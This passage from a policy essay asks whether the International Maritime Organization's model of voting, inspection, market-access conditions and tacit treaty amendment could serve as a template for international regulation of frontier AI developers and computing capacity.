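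The parties would also have to agree on how to count each country's computing capacity. Every ship has a flag and a measured tonnage, but a data centre can stand in one country, belong to a company from another and serve customers in a third. Counted by ownership, China's share of AI computing capacity was just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks may make up about a third of China's total capacity. Capacity also doesn't show who is building the most advanced models, because the leading developers leave a lot of it to others, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out.

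The count would also go out of date quickly. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a year-old count would miss about 70% of the chips in use. Together, these problems are a good reason to leave out the capacity test unless large states refuse to join without it.

### Where the comparison with ships holds

An AI agreement could copy the voting rules fairly easily, but it would also need a way to find out who is breaking it. Shipping has several checks that reinforce one another, because a ship has one flag, needs certificates and insurance, and has to enter ports to earn money.

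A trained AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. Copies can run in several countries at once, and no register records them. A government can detain a dangerous ship when it discovers one, which works well enough for shipping, but it cannot recall a model that someone has stolen or published. Enforcing AI rules only after discovering a danger would therefore often be too late.

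Surveys carry over to AI better. Developers can change a model after its tests, and Trager and colleagues note that systems built on top of an existing model can transform its capabilities. An AI regulator could require new tests after a major change, as the code for autonomous ships does after some software updates. But the regulator would have to define "major" for a product that changes far more often than a ship does.

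Insurance is a weaker comparison. A shipowner who loses cover can hardly trade, so insurers help to enforce the rules without any government asking them to. AI developers face no equivalent requirement in most countries. Trager and colleagues want legislators to add new forms of liability alongside licensing, which might eventually give insurers a similar role.

The strongest models pose the most difficult problem because a company can use them internally, for research or to write its own software, without ever offering them for sale. A ship, by contrast, must enter ports to earn money. Checks at the border of a market would miss a model used only internally. The Council of Europe's convention has a similar gap because it exempts systems not yet available for use.

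The best reply is that building such a model is hard to hide. It takes large data centres, which are fixed in place and use a lot of electricity, and few companies can afford them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A regulator could therefore act before training starts. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, developers would submit details of their training procedures, data and hardware in advance, and the regulator could check that they used the hardware they had named. The plan would cover models for internal use as well as those for sale.

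That reply is convincing for the newest models but gets weaker as they age. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so many more organizations can use a stolen copy than could have made the original. Better algorithms also let smaller developers reach the same capability later with fewer chips. A regime like ship inspection would work best while a few companies are training a model, and would become less effective as copies or equivalent models spread. It could still be worth having because it would give governments time to prepare for that spread.

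### What could replace port inspection?

Conditions on market access would be the closest equivalent to port inspection. A company that wanted to sell an AI service in a member country would show a certificate from its home regulator, and the member country could run its own tests if it had clear grounds for doubt. Member countries should apply the same conditions to companies from non-member countries, just as MARPOL bars its parties from treating the ships of non-parties more favourably. Otherwise developers would have a reason to move to a country that had not joined.

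Such conditions can influence countries that never agreed to them. Trager and colleagues cite the EU's data protection law. Large technology companies followed it to keep access to the European market, and it affected government regulation in at least 120 countries. Trager and colleagues also propose banning goods whose supply chains use uncertified AI, but this would be very hard to enforce. A customs officer can check a ship's certificate but cannot tell whether an engineer used a foreign model to design a pump. Limiting the ban to AI services and to products that contain a model would be more practical.

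Cloud services could help with models that never reach the market. Trager and colleagues would require a licence for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The operators would have to refuse unlicensed developers and report any customer training a frontier model. A developer might split its training among several operators to stay below the threshold, so all operators should report to one place.

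Under this check, several of the largest owners of computing capacity would be reporting on themselves, because they also develop their own models. Ports mostly avoid this conflict of interest. Regulators would therefore need the right to enter these companies' data centres and examine their records directly.

Governments could also act earlier, when companies buy the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, so governments would have few suppliers to control. The United States already restricts sales to China, with mixed results. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. Export controls also let the few states that make chips or chipmaking equipment decide who can buy chips, and other parties might not trust those states to use that power only for safety.

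*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main international proposals all assume tools that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a developer trained a model as it claimed. For now, inspectors would have to rely on company records, site visits and interviews. Audits of flag states also depend heavily on documents, so this is a less serious limitation than it sounds. The lack of ready tools is a reason to begin with audits of national regulators, which are less ambitious but need no new technology.

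### There is no treaty to amend

Tacit acceptance is a way to amend a treaty that states have already joined, and there is no global treaty on AI safety. The draft clause would save no time until the states it was meant to bind had explicitly accepted the treaty containing it. SOLAS 1974 took almost 67 months to get through that stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the international proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation, so there is no text to ratify yet. This is the most serious objection to copying the IMO, and each reply to it has a drawback.

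One reply is to keep the founding treaty short. States would ratify a few general duties, the amendment clause and a modest first annex, and leave most technical disputes for later. The treaty could enter into force after perhaps ten ratifications. The Council of Europe's convention is a discouraging precedent, because its duties are mild and it needed only five ratifications, yet it had one after more than two years. Ratification might be slower for a treaty with a tacit acceptance clause, since governments would know that the annex could grow without their signature. Strict limits on the annex's contents would reassure some governments but restrict what the treaty could do about unforeseen dangers.

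A small founding group could move faster. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a few states if necessary, and think the prospect of being left out might help persuade more states to agree. With eight founders, six votes would adopt an amendment if all eight voted, and three objections would block it. Like new parties to SOLAS, later members would accept the annex as it stood when they joined. States that had no part in writing the rules might resent that, which is why Trager and colleagues want countries without leading developers on the board from the start.

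Which countries found the group matters more than how many do. A group that included the United States would cover most of the world's AI chips from the first day, while one without it would have at most 28% and would have to rely on the size of its markets. Rival groups could also form, since China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference report. If one group formed around the United States and another around China, developers could face two incompatible annexes, as makers of ballast water systems faced both IMO and American approval rules.

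States could also use existing bodies. The IMO, ICAO and the UN's vehicle forum have treaties in force, working amendment procedures and national inspectors, and all three are already writing rules for autonomous machines. States could add requirements for AI on ships to SOLAS, for example, without a new treaty. Using these bodies is the quickest route for AI in vehicles, aircraft and ships, but it does not fully cover general-purpose models, since the same model might help navigate a ship and write software for a bank. A maritime regulator can examine the navigation system, but it has no authority over the company that trained the underlying model, and no transport body is responsible for the model's use in a cyberattack.

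The last reply is that states may not need a treaty. Trager and colleagues argue that their proposed organization would not need treaty powers, because countries would follow its standards to keep access to trade. They point out that states set up the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections, without a treaty. ICANN, the private body that manages internet domain names, doesn't have one either.

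National laws could then refer to the organization's standards "as amended". When the organization revised a test, the new version would apply in each country after a set period unless its legislature objected. This would work much like tacit acceptance, and it could start once a few states had passed such laws. But some legislatures would refuse to give a foreign body that much influence, and some constitutions might forbid it. A government could also repeal the reference whenever it became inconvenient, without breaking any international promise.

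That weakness matters less in the early years, when the standards will be crude and states will want to change them often. A founding group of states could use an AI annex under their own laws for two or three years, much as flag states can now use the IMO's voluntary code. They could then negotiate a treaty around a text that their regulators had already applied, though they would still have to ratify it.
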